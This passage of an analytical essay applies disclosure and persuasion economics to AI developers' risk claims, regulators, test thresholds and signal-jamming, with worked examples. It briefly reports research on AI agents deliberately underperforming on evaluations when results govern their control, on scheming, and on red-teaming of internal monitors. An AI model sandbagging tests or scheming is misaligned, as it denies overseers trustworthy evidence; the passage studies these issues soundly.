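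California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, which covers exaggeration as well as concealment. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The cap also weakens the mechanism in Kartik's model, where a bigger lie always costs more, because a company that already expects the maximum fine faces no larger fine for exaggerating further. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

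The European Union's penalties are larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving misleading information in response to a Commission request. The risk of a fine makes a developer's answers to the Commission more credible than its statements in interviews.

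Under American securities law, buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the documents for a share sale without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For other statements to investors, they generally have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. These suits mostly punish companies for understating dangers, since shareholders lose money when a hidden danger comes to light but seldom when an advertised danger proves imaginary. An exception is a danger claim that is also a boast about capability. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission made two investment firms pay a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI.

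For forecasts, k is close to zero. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and publicly says 25 percent runs little risk, because no outcome could refute either figure and usually no document records what he believed. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Securities law also protects many forward-looking statements with proper cautions, but not those made in an initial public offering.

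Stricter penalties for false test results could therefore lead developers to exaggerate in the accompanying forecasts instead. A regulator reading a developer's announcement should discount the test results only slightly and treat the stated probability of catastrophe as cheap talk.

### A sender who understates

With a downward bias, the model's results reverse. At b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, a developer whose system has a danger of 0.40 claims 0.30, and regulators add the difference back. Developers of systems below about 0.12 all claim "harmless", and regulators respond as if the danger were 0.06. Regulators can now infer the danger more precisely from claims near the top of the scale than from reassurances. Naive listeners take too few precautions, which could do more damage than taking too many.

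The value of k can differ between understating and overstating a danger. Lawsuits and accidents expose concealed dangers more readily than invented ones, so understating probably has the higher cost. If k is 1 for understatement and 0.25 for overstatement, a developer with a bias of 0.05 understates by at most 0.05 but overstates by up to 0.20. When such a developer claims 0.50, the true value is 0.55 if it is understating and 0.32 if it is overstating. A regulator that does not know the direction should therefore correct more for possible overstatement than for possible understatement, even if it thinks the two are equally likely.

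## Evidence that can be checked, and what silence reveals

Regulators can correct for exaggeration if they know how much developers usually exaggerate. Omission is a separate problem, because a developer can say nothing false and still leave out the test that went badly or, if it wants to cause alarm, the nine that went well. Test logs, or a model that an auditor can run, are hard to fake but easy to withhold. Economists call communicating through such evidence verifiable disclosure.

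### Why silence should mean the worst

In separate 1981 papers, Grossman and Milgrom studied a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, summarizes their finding that the seller must disclose everything, because a rational buyer would assume the worst about anything left out.

Suppose that each developer's danger level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that each has a test result proving its exact level. Everyone knows that the developers have these results and want the mildest possible rules. If all of them stayed silent, regulators would set rules for the average danger, 0.5, so developers below 0.5 would do better by publishing. The silent ones would then average 0.75, so those between 0.5 and 0.75 would publish too. The average of the rest would be 0.875, and so on. This process, which economists call unravelling,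 stops only when every developer has published, except perhaps one with the worst possible result.

If developers want as much alarm as possible, the same steps run from the most dangerous system down to the least, and regulators treat silence as proof that a system is harmless. Regulators would learn nothing from cheap talk by developers this biased, but checkable evidence lets them learn how dangerous each system is, even if no law requires publication.

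Wu proves that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the sender can prove any true fact and always wants to push the receiver in the same direction, and the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. The receiver must also know that the sender has the evidence and which direction it wants to push. Outsiders often don't know whether an AI developer has the evidence or which way it wants to push them.

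### Developers who may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) showed that unravelling stops early if the sender may have no evidence. Suppose half of developers have a test result and nobody else can tell which half. A developer that has one and wants to seem safe publishes it if the danger is below some cut-off c.

Out of 100 developers, 50 have no evidence, and their danger averages 0.5. Another 50 × (1 − c) are hiding results between c and 1, which average (1 + c)/2. Regulators respond to silence with the average of the two groups. That average must equal c, because a developer at the cut-off is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet:

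[ 50 × 0.5 + 50 × (1 − c) × (1 + c)/2 ] / [ 50 + 50 × (1 − c) ] = c

This simplifies to c² − 4c + 2 = 0, so c = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Developers reveal results up to 0.586 and hide worse ones. A developer that wants to seem dangerous reveals results above 0.414 and hides milder ones.

If a share p of developers has evidence, the cut-off for those that want to seem safe is 1/(1 + √(1 − p)). This has the same form as the cut-off for honest developers whom regulators suspect of alarmism, because developers without evidence are silent at every level of danger, just as alarmists say "grave" at every level. As before, a system is catastrophic if its level of danger is above 0.9, which has a prior probability of 10 percent.

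| Share of developers with evidence | Developers that want to seem safe hide results above | Probability of catastrophe after silence | Developers that want to seem dangerous hide results below | Probability of catastrophe after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.586 | 14% | 0.414 | 7% |
| 75% | 0.667 | 20% | 0.333 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.760 | 32% | 0.240 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.909 | 91% | 0.091 | 1% |

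Regulators are right on average about silent developers, so the developers as a group gain nothing from hiding results. But a developer with a harmless system and no way to prove it gets rules set at 0.586, the same as one hiding a result of 0.95.

If a law makes every developer test, and everyone knows that they have, the share with evidence rises to 100 percent, the upper cut-off rises to 1 and the lower one falls to 0. Developers that want to seem safe can no longer hide a bad result by appearing not to have one. Vague warnings also stop working for developers that want to cause alarm, because regulators will assume that an executive who calls a model frightening but publishes no test results is hiding mild ones. This is a good argument for requiring tests even if companies can keep the results private. The requirement doesn't settle who designs the test or how hard the company tries to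 get a true result.

Unless testing is required, some developers may prefer not to know what a test would show. A plaintiff could later find a bad result that a developer hid, and a company that fears this more than strict rules will not test. Apart from that risk, a cheap test is attractive. In the example, a developer that wants to seem safe expects a response of 0.586 if it does not test and an average of 0.414 if it does, since it can publish a good result and hide a bad one.

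Publishing can also hurt a developer, for example by giving useful information to competitors (Verrecchia 1983). Suppose every developer has evidence, but publishing it does a developer as much harm as rules stricter by 0.1. Developers that want to seem safe then hide any evidence of danger above 0.8. Regulators respond to silence with rules at 0.9, so a developer at 0.8 does equally well by publishing or staying silent.

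Required testing also works less well if regulators do not know which way a developer leans. Suppose every developer has evidence, but half want to seem safe and half want to seem dangerous. If regulators assume a danger level of 0.5 when a developer is silent, the first half hide results above 0.5 and the other half hide results below it. The hidden results average exactly 0.5, so regulators' assumption is correct, yet half of all results stay hidden. If only one developer in ten wants to seem dangerous, regulators assume 0.75 instead, and the other nine hide any result above that. People who disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerates or plays down danger therefore also disagree about how to interpret what it leaves out.

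### Listeners who do not suspect enough

Unravelling also requires listeners to assume the worst when a speaker stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game with one sender and one receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback.

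Jin and colleagues also asked both senders and receivers what they expected. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average, and those who withheld more expected receivers to be less suspicious of silence. This suggests that senders withheld information because they expected to benefit, rather than because they misunderstood the game.

If receivers are even slightly less suspicious of silence than they should be, developers can hide their worst results. Suppose again that every developer has evidence and wants to seem safe. If receivers who hear nothing move only halfway from 0.5 to the correct estimate, their estimate of the danger settles at 0.667. Developers then hide every result above 0.667, and those results average 0.833. If receivers move nine tenths of the way, their estimate settles at 0.909, and developers still hide the worst 9 percent of results, which a regulator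 concerned with catastrophe most needs to see.

Regulators get as little feedback about unpublished reports as about warnings. They could follow a fixed rule, such as treating any missing result as a failed test, instead of relying on experience.

### Rivals who warn each other

Other developers also hear warnings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper posted by the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a race can make warnings look manipulative, because a lab that slows its rival gains ground. In the model, two competing labs each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

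The paper reports two main results. First, because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they keep their risk thresholds so high that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap (hysteresis is the dependence of an outcome on where things started). Second, a lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. A warning is as credible as possible only when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself.

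An example with invented numbers shows how such effects can arise. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each lab 100, and the only way to prevent it is for both labs to pause for a safety project that costs each of them 10. If one lab goes ahead while the other pauses, it gains 30 from its lead and the other loses 30. Pausing together is worthwhile for both if the probability of danger is above 10 percent. But a lab that expects its rival to pause will do the same only if 100 times that probability is more than 10 + 30, so the probability must be above 40 percent. Neither lab will ever pause alone, so if both are already racing, the probability can rise far above 40 percent without either stopping, unless each expects the other to stop too.

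Suppose one lab's evidence has to persuade the other. The probability of danger starts at 10 percent, and a test sounds an alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not. An alarm from a test that the labs agreed on beforehand raises the estimate to 67 percent, which is enough for joint action. But suppose the lab ran ten such independent tests and shows its rival only one alarm. Ten tests of a safe system will produce at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time, so the same alarm now raises the estimate only to 22 percent. The rival carries on, even if all ten tests sounded the alarm and the lab showed only the most striking one.

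If the rival has a similar model and can run the test itself, a second alarm raises its estimate from 22 to 83 percent, and a test with no alarm lowers it to 3 percent. This assumes that a false alarm in one lab does not make one in the other more likely. A rival that only reads a summary cannot update its estimate this way and would have to ask for the other nine results.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* also assesses how well current warning systems resist strategic use. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper's advice on verification is convincing for labs that are roughly level, which also have the most to fear from each other.

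Letting a rival verify a warning is risky, because to check the evidence the rival must learn how capable the other lab's system is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a lagging developer that learns its rival is close to deployment may release an unsafe system first, to avoid losing everything. In that model, verification helps while neither side is close to deployment but can cause a rush to deploy once one is, so the paper recommends combining it with a way of sharing the prize. A lab with an alarming result could instead show it to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who would confirm the danger to the rival without revealing how far ahead the lab is.

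### What outsiders can check in a danger claim

A single claim usually mixes evidence that outsiders can check with statements they can't check. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, a document like OpenAI's system cards, is an example. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google reported material improvement on cyber-attack tasks, including help that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks tenfold or more, and wrote that the model had "passed our early warning alert threshold".

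Outsiders with access to the model and the tasks can check the improvement by repeating the tests. They can check that a score is above the threshold if Google publishes both numbers. They cannot tell from the card whether Google chose the right threshold or how many other tests it ran. Nobody can yet check the tenfold saving, because it is a forecast about attackers.

Wu's model suggests that hard evidence can make the unverified claims that come with it informative. In one example, half of all job applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. All of them would rather work in finance, and a degree proves that an applicant is skilled but not in which field. Without degrees, a firm would reject everyone whatever they said. With degrees, it can hire some applicants based on which job they request. Analysts request finance, while accountants request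 finance half the time and accounting otherwise. The firm can therefore fully believe a request for accounting. An applicant with a degree who requests finance has a two in three chance of being an analyst, so the firm hires only some of these applicants. Similarly, a developer's interpretation of its own test results deserves some weight if auditors have confirmed the results, and more if the interpretation goes against the developer's interest.

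Outsiders have much less evidence about models that companies use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send in quarterly summaries, and that the EU's code of practice asks how a model has been used. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about it. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions:

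| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on public tests of AI research and coding; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests; only someone with company records can check the computing |
| Use | How long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Auditors with access to logs |
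| Safety measures | Whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors | Auditors who can attack the monitors themselves |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; how many employees have access | Auditors and, in part, employees |

Such a list is useful mainly because it makes omissions visible. A developer can plausibly have no result from a difficult biology test, but it can hardly claim not to know roughly how many employees use its model. If the question is on a standard form, regulators can treat a blank as bad news, and unravelling could work. Charnock and colleagues also want scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A fixed schedule would stop developers from reporting only after a good result. The tests may be becoming less informative, though, because the best models score close to the maximum.

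Charnock and colleagues recognise that admitting models work with little human oversight could attract regulators, and that a visible shift of computing power to internal research could push rivals to speed up. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to auditors and regulators. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but a summary also lets a developer be vague about whatever looks worst, so its value depends on whether someone independent has seen the details.

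Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used such access to spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic may not have known about these weaknesses, so its earlier silence about them was not necessarily concealment. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, but outsiders could not repeat that measurement without similar access.

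Some evidence of danger should stay secret because it would help attackers, which gives developers a legitimate reason for silence. Suppose every developer has tested its system and wants to seem safe, and the results are spread evenly from 0 (safest) to 1 (most dangerous). One in five has a result too hazardous to publish, whatever its system's level of danger. The others can also stay silent, since outsiders can't tell the two groups apart, and will do so if their results are above 0.691. Out of 100 developers, about 45 then stay silent, 20 for a good reason and 25 to hide bad results.

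*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a way to separate these groups. A committee would have to approve each decision to withhold, and a public log would record the kind of material withheld, when the committee would reconsider and who signed. If the committee approved only the 20 genuine cases, the other 25 would have no approval to point to and would have to publish or let regulators assume the worst. A redacted report gives a weaker version of the same protection. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a redacted version of Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview, so readers know that something is missing but not whether an outsider agreed to withhold it.

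A test that would help attackers is more likely to come from a dangerous system, so regulators should not treat an approved case as average, as the example does. The log's reliability would also depend on its committee. The proposal lets a company's own safety team replace the outside specialist where the knowledge is proprietary, although it still requires a named external reviewer for the stronger claims.

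## Choosing the test before the result is known

A developer that publishes every result in full may still have chosen which test to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) showed that this choice alone can change a receiver's decision, even when the receiver fully understands what the sender is doing. In their model, the sender has no private information. It openly picks a test before anyone knows the result, and must then report the result truthfully.

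"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and he must by law report whatever he finds. Only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, but with the right investigation he can get 60 percent of all defendants convicted. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer that chooses which tests to run and reports every result.

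### Two developers and one regulator

Suppose a regulator imposes strict rules on a model if it is at least 50 percent likely to be dangerous, and 30 of every 100 models are dangerous. Without a test, the regulator never acts, and with a perfect test it acts on 30 models. A developer that wants strict rules can do better with a test that flags all 30 dangerous models and 30 of the 70 safe ones. Each of the 60 flagged models is then exactly 50 percent likely to be dangerous, so the regulator acts on all of them.

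Now suppose that the developer wants no action and that 60 models in 100 are dangerous, so the regulator acts unless it learns something reassuring. The developer's best test would clear all 40 safe models and 40 of the 60 dangerous ones, so half of the cleared models would be dangerous. At exactly 50 percent this regulator would still act, so the developer has to clear slightly fewer dangerous models. If it clears 39, a cleared model has a 49.4 percent chance of being dangerous. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this adjustment by assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

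Neither test deceives the regulator. In the first case it believes that 60 models have a 50 percent chance of being dangerous and that 40 have none, which averages out at the original 30 percent. In the second it believes 50 percent of 80 models and 100 percent of 20, which averages 60 percent. Each belief is correct. But the regulator makes as many mistakes as it would with no test at all:

| Mistakes per 100 models | No test | Developer's test | Perfect test |
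|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dangerous, developer wants action | 30 dangerous models left alone | 30 safe models restricted | 0 |
| 60 dangerous, developer wants no action | 40 safe models restricted | 40 dangerous models left alone | 0 |

The regulator gains nothing because the result the developer wants leaves it exactly indifferent between acting and not acting. If a flagged model had a 55 percent chance of being dangerous, the regulator would gain by acting on the flag, but the developer could then flag a few more safe models and the regulator would still act.

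The results the developer does not want are conclusive. In the first case every unflagged model is safe, and in the second every model that fails is dangerous. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, a receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain to be right.

If p is the prior probability of danger and T the probability at which the regulator acts, a developer that wants action can get a share p/T of models flagged when p is below T. A developer that wants no action can get a share (1 − p)/(1 − T) cleared when p is above T. In the earlier example, the precaution costs 5 percent of the harm it prevents and the chance of danger is 10 percent, so the regulator should take the precaution by default. A developer that dislikes the precaution can design a test that clears 95 percent of models, including almost half of the dangerous ones, while the regulator's average loss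 stays at 5 percent of the harm.

Test design has this power only because the regulator's response jumps when the probability of danger reaches a fixed threshold. If the strictness of the rules rose in proportion to that probability, the average strictness would be the same whatever the test, and a developer that wanted the rules as strict or as loose as possible would gain nothing by choosing the test. A developer that likes what the regulator does by default has no reason to test. In the first case, a developer that wanted no action would prefer that nobody ran a test.

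### Where to put the threshold

Real tests cannot sort safe models from dangerous ones at will. The developer's freedom lies mostly in choosing tasks and setting the score that counts as alarming. Suppose a test has ten hacking tasks. A safe model solves each with probability 0.2 and a dangerous one with probability 0.6, independently. The table shows what happens at different thresholds:

| Tasks solved before a model is flagged | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models flagged | Prior 30%: danger after a flag | Prior 60%: danger after a clearance |
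|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 99.8% | 41% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 99% | 57% | 3% |
| 4 | 12% | 95% | 77% | 9% |
| 5 | 3% | 83% | 92% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.1% | 38% | 99% | 48% |
| 8 | almost 0% | 17% | almost 100% | 56% |

With a prior of 30 percent, a developer that wants action sets the threshold at three. At two it would flag more models, but the regulator would ignore the flags. A "cannot rule out" standard works roughly like this low threshold, since it flags any model whose results do not clearly show that it is safe. With a prior of 60 percent, a developer that wants no action sets the threshold at seven, which clears 62 percent of the dangerous models. A framework that requires proof of a dangerous ability before raising the alarm works like this high threshold.

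A flag under the lenient threshold should therefore carry much less weight than a flag under the demanding one, while a clearance under the lenient threshold should carry much more than one under the demanding threshold. A regulator that reads only "flagged" or "cleared" in a headline won't know how much weight to give the result.

A low threshold does not prove that whoever set it wants to raise alarm, though. If 30 percent of models are dangerous and a regulator thinks missing one is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, it would choose a threshold of three too. For some dangers, a "cannot rule out" standard might also flag every model. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, argues that tests of what a model does cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives, because they cover only its output in the test environment. If no model can pass, a flag has a likelihood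 ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a model is dangerous.

OpenAI's 2024 rating of its GPT-4o model shows how much a rating can depend on the rule used to set it. The company rated the model's text a medium risk for persuasion and its voice a low one. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, uses the case to show how mixed findings end up under a single label. The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive on average than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI's stated rule was that a model's overall rating is the highest it gets in any category, so it rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall.

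A rule that flagged the model only if it beat the professionals on average would have cleared it. Under a rule that flagged any model with at least one win in twelve comparisons, a model with only a 10 percent chance of winning each one would be flagged 72 percent of the time. OpenAI's rating is weak evidence about its motives, since a medium rating still allowed release.

The wording of a test can also affect its results. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) simulated it with AI models as the attackers. Changing the instructions changed both the attacks the models generated and the harms found. A developer could therefore influence what a test finds without changing the model, the tasks or the threshold.

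Work applying this theory to AI has tended to study strategic parties other than developers. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) puts an AI system in the prosecutor's role and a human user in the judge's, and examines how well the user can still do when the system chooses the scheme that best serves its own ends. In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), the strategic party is an AI agent under evaluation, which can perform below its ability but not above it. The agent would show its full ability if nothing depended on the result, but when the result governs how people control it later, the evaluation affects its behaviour as well as measuring it.

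### If the developer can change the test in private

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor cannot keep rerunning his investigation until he likes the result. They defend this assumption with cases where outside rules enforce it. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. AI developers mostly set their own rules for running tests and reporting the results.

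Suppose the developer that wants no action has a test that clears two in three dangerous models by luck, so a second run can come out differently. If the developer quietly reruns every failed test once and reports the better result, it clears eight in nine dangerous models. A cleared model is then 57 percent likely to be dangerous. A regulator that doesn't know about the reruns will leave 53 dangerous models alone instead of 40. A regulator that suspects the reruns will act on every model, so the developer loses the benefit of all 80 clearances it would have had without them. The developer is therefore better off if it can't cheat and regulators know it can't.

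*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the cases in between, using the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes publishes whatever a political leader prefers. Suppose regulators know that the developer interferes with one test result in ten and always reports "cleared" in those cases. The developer can still get 80 models cleared, but only if the official test clears 63 percent of dangerous models instead of 67. The more often the developer interferes, the stricter the official test has to be. If it interferes more than two thirds of the time, regulators will not believe a clearance even if the official test is perfect, and the number of models that escape the rules falls from 80 to none.

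Developers can also redesign a test instead of rerunning it. Their closest equivalent to a registered test is a safety framework, which sets thresholds and promises evaluations. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. In 64 percent of the material changes, the developer's account of the revision did not make clear what had changed and in which direction, including the 30 percent of changes it did not mention at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less open about these (70 percent unclear or unmentioned) than about changes that strengthened one (52 percent).

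Developers vary a good deal in how they report revisions. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, while xAI gave no account of any of its four revisions. The figures cover security and governance promises as well as tests. An AI model first coded the changes and Zhu adjudicated about a third of its rows, but no second person coded them independently. A determined reader can usually compare the old and new texts, but one who relies on a developer's summary will often not learn whether the test has changed.

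Leaving out a test's result matters less if everyone knows the test was run. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the sender conceal results changes nothing as long as the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify any result the sender discloses, because the receiver then treats a missing result as a bad one. Developers could meet the first condition by registering in advance each test, its threshold and the permitted number of runs.

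But registration alone only puts the developer in the prosecutor's position. In the two examples, the regulator would know exactly how to interpret each result but would still make 30 mistakes per 100 models in the first and 40 in the second.

### Letting someone else set the test

The regulator does better when it, or someone with the same aims, chooses the test. With the ten hacking tasks and a prior of 30 percent, a regulator that weighs both kinds of mistake equally would set the threshold at five and make about 7 mistakes per 100 models, compared with 23 at the developer's threshold of three. With a prior of 60 percent, it would set the threshold at four and make about 8 mistakes, compared with 37 at the developer's threshold of seven.

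An outside tester does not help much if the developer picks the tester. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises American proposals for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would certify AI developers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five of them, whose certificates would help a company in court. Developers would typically choose and pay their certifier, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Judging by the model, the problem would remain even if every certifier were incorruptible, because a developer could choose its threshold by choosing among certifiers whose thresholds differ.

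A regulator's test also loses value as developers learn what is in it. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator that wants developers to improve at everything that matters to society but knows only some of the relevant tasks. If it publishes a fixed test, developers work on that test and neglect the rest. If it draws tasks at random and keeps them private, developers who want a good score have to prepare more broadly. But each round reveals some of the private tasks. In one version of the model, the resulting damage is at most n/(n + N) of its maximum, where n is the number of tasks revealed so far and N the number of all relevant tasks. With 1,000 relevant tasks and ten revealed each week, this limit reaches 9 percent after ten weeks and 50 percent after a hundred. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can recover by continually adding tasks it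 did not know about before. Developers in the paper want high scores, but one that wants to look safe could equally train its AI to behave well on the tasks it expects.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI models played the strategic actors. Private tests brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The rule for judging the evidence also needs care. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a regulator can design a rule that works even when companies act strategically if any mixture of non-compliant evidence also counts as non-compliant. Otherwise, the regulator may not be able to.

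A developer's reaction to an outside test can be informative. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, extended the theory to senders and receivers who start with different beliefs. Suppose the strictness of the rules equals the regulator's probability of danger, which starts at 30 percent, and the developer wants the strictest rules it can get. If the developer privately puts the probability at 60 percent, it wants a perfect test because it expects the test to double the average strictness. If it privately puts the probability at 10 percent and has been exaggerating, it would rather avoid the test because it expects the average strictness to fall to a third. A developer that warns loudly and welcomes a test it did not design is therefore more likely to believe its own warning. The inference is weaker when the regulator acts at a fixed threshold, because then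 even a sincere developer would prefer a test that sometimes flags safe systems as dangerous.

Regulators and governments have their own motives, and a government could choose a threshold to favour or punish a company. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in August that the Trump administration's approach to evaluating models fails to build public trust, which it considers the whole point of having someone else check a company's claims. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes disclosing who designed a test, how they designed it and when they last updated it, while keeping the current questions secret. It concedes that this would not stop anyone from designing a test strategically, but outsiders could then see the design and challenge it.

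## Signal-jamming and hidden actions that shift the evidence

Registering a test in advance commits a developer only to the choices that outsiders can see. The developer can run exactly the test it registered and still spend either two days or two months getting the model to do its best, and outsiders can't tell which from the score. Economists call a hidden action that shifts the evidence signal-jamming. The developer reports the score accurately after influencing it, whereas the sender in Kartik's model lies by reporting a number it knows to be false.

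### Managers, predators and share prices

The idea comes from work on careers. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999), whose model dates from 1982, studies managers whose employers judge their ability from results. Results depend on ability, effort and luck, so a manager can look abler by working harder. Employers know this and allow for it. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu 2018) corrects some mathematical errors and shows that the paper's findings stay qualitatively the same.

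Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986) gave the idea its name. In their model, a newcomer to a market does not know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay. An established firm can depress that profit, for instance by cutting prices, so that the newcomer's prospects look worse. The established firm is not trying to prove anything about itself, because everyone already knows what kind of firm it is.

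Most of the earlier models assume that the sender knows the state, but signal-jamming does not require this. A developer that has no idea how dangerous its new model is can still gain by pushing the test result up or down.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to managers who care about today's share price. They can raise current earnings at the expense of later ones, for example by spending less on client service, and investors cannot easily tell this from a real improvement. Investors expect this inflation and correct for it, but managers inflate earnings anyway.

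### The model with a known motive

Suppose a regulator sees one test result for each system:

result = true danger + hidden effort + noise

Danger averages 10 points with a variance of 4, so a typical system is about 2 points from the average. The noise averages zero and has a variance of 1. If the regulator knew the effort, it would subtract that effort from the result and then move its estimate 80% of the way from 10 to the corrected result, because danger accounts for 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the variance.

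Now suppose the developer gains 1 for each point the regulator's estimate rises and loses e²/2 by exerting effort e. Each extra unit of effort raises the estimate by 0.8, while the marginal loss is e, so the developer chooses e = 0.8. The regulator can work this out, so it subtracts 0.8 from every result.

If a system has a danger of 13 and the test has no noise, the result is 13.8. The regulator corrects this to 13 and estimates the danger at 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 12.4. The estimate would also have been 12.4 if the developer had made no effort and the regulator had expected none, so the developer gained nothing from the 0.32 it spent.

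As with exaggeration in Kartik's model, the developer would be worse off if it stopped on its own. If it made no effort, the regulator would still subtract 0.8, the estimate would be 11.76, and the developer would lose 0.64 to save 0.32. Stein compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

A stronger motive increases the waste but doesn't mislead anyone. A developer that gains 10 per point puts in an effort of 8 at a cost of 32, and the regulator subtracts 8 from the result, which still explains 80 percent of the variance in danger.

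Developers put more effort into influencing better tests, because regulators rely on them more. If the noise variance fell to 0.25, the weight on the result and the developer's effort would both rise to 0.94, though regulators would still learn more than before. Repeated tests of the same system reduce effort. At the original noise level, a second test would get a weight of only 0.44, because the first would already have removed much of the uncertainty. But developers release new models every few months, and each release makes the next result important again. Stein's managers are in the same position, because their firms' underlying earnings keep changing.

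Stein also shows how large the waste can be. Managers in his model sell a share π of their stock at the market price each year, investors put a weight α on current earnings, and r is the interest rate that investors require. The managers then sacrifice any hidden investment whose yearly return is below

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r) − 1

With π = 0, managers require a return of r on hidden projects, which is efficient. With r and π both at 10 percent and α at one half, they require 83 percent. Managers who sell only a tenth of their shares each year would therefore give up hidden projects that return 80 percent, even though investors see through the inflated earnings.

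For an AI developer, the sacrificed investment could be safety work. Engineers who spend a month extracting a frightening demonstration from a model are not spending that month fixing what they found. In Stein's model, the pressure to sacrifice investment is highest when a company needs to issue shares. He also points out that managers are least likely to cut the spending that shows most clearly in the accounts, such as new factories, so healthy spending there doesn't prove that they have sacrificed nothing. A published safety budget doesn't prove it either, for the same reason.

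### When the regulator does not know the motive

The regulator in this example can subtract the right amount because it knows what the developer gains. In the lecture slides *Reporting Bias*, Nguyen (2015) derives a model by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) in which the audience lacks this knowledge. A manager knows how much he would gain from a higher share price, and may even want a lower one, but investors know only the average gain and how widely gains vary.

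Let the developer's gain per point average 1, as before, but with a variance of 4. If gains follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of developers have a negative gain and want their systems to look safer than they are. They make a negative effort, which here means doing something to lower the result. A developer with gain x makes an effort of βx, where β is the weight that the regulator puts on the result. The regulator can subtract only the average effort. The rest varies from one developer to another with a variance of 4β², and works like extra noise:

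β = 4 / (4 + 1 + 4β²)

This rearranges to 4β³ + 5β = 4, so β is about 0.61. β is also the share of the variance in danger that the result explains. That share was 0.80 when the regulator knew the motive.

In the next table, only the uncertainty about the motive varies. A system counts as catastrophic if its danger is above 14, which has a prior probability of 2.3 percent. The last column is for a result 5 points higher than the regulator expected.

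| Variance of the developer's gain | Weight on the result, and share of variance explained | Probability of catastrophe after the high result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 23% |
| 16 | 0.47 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 7% |

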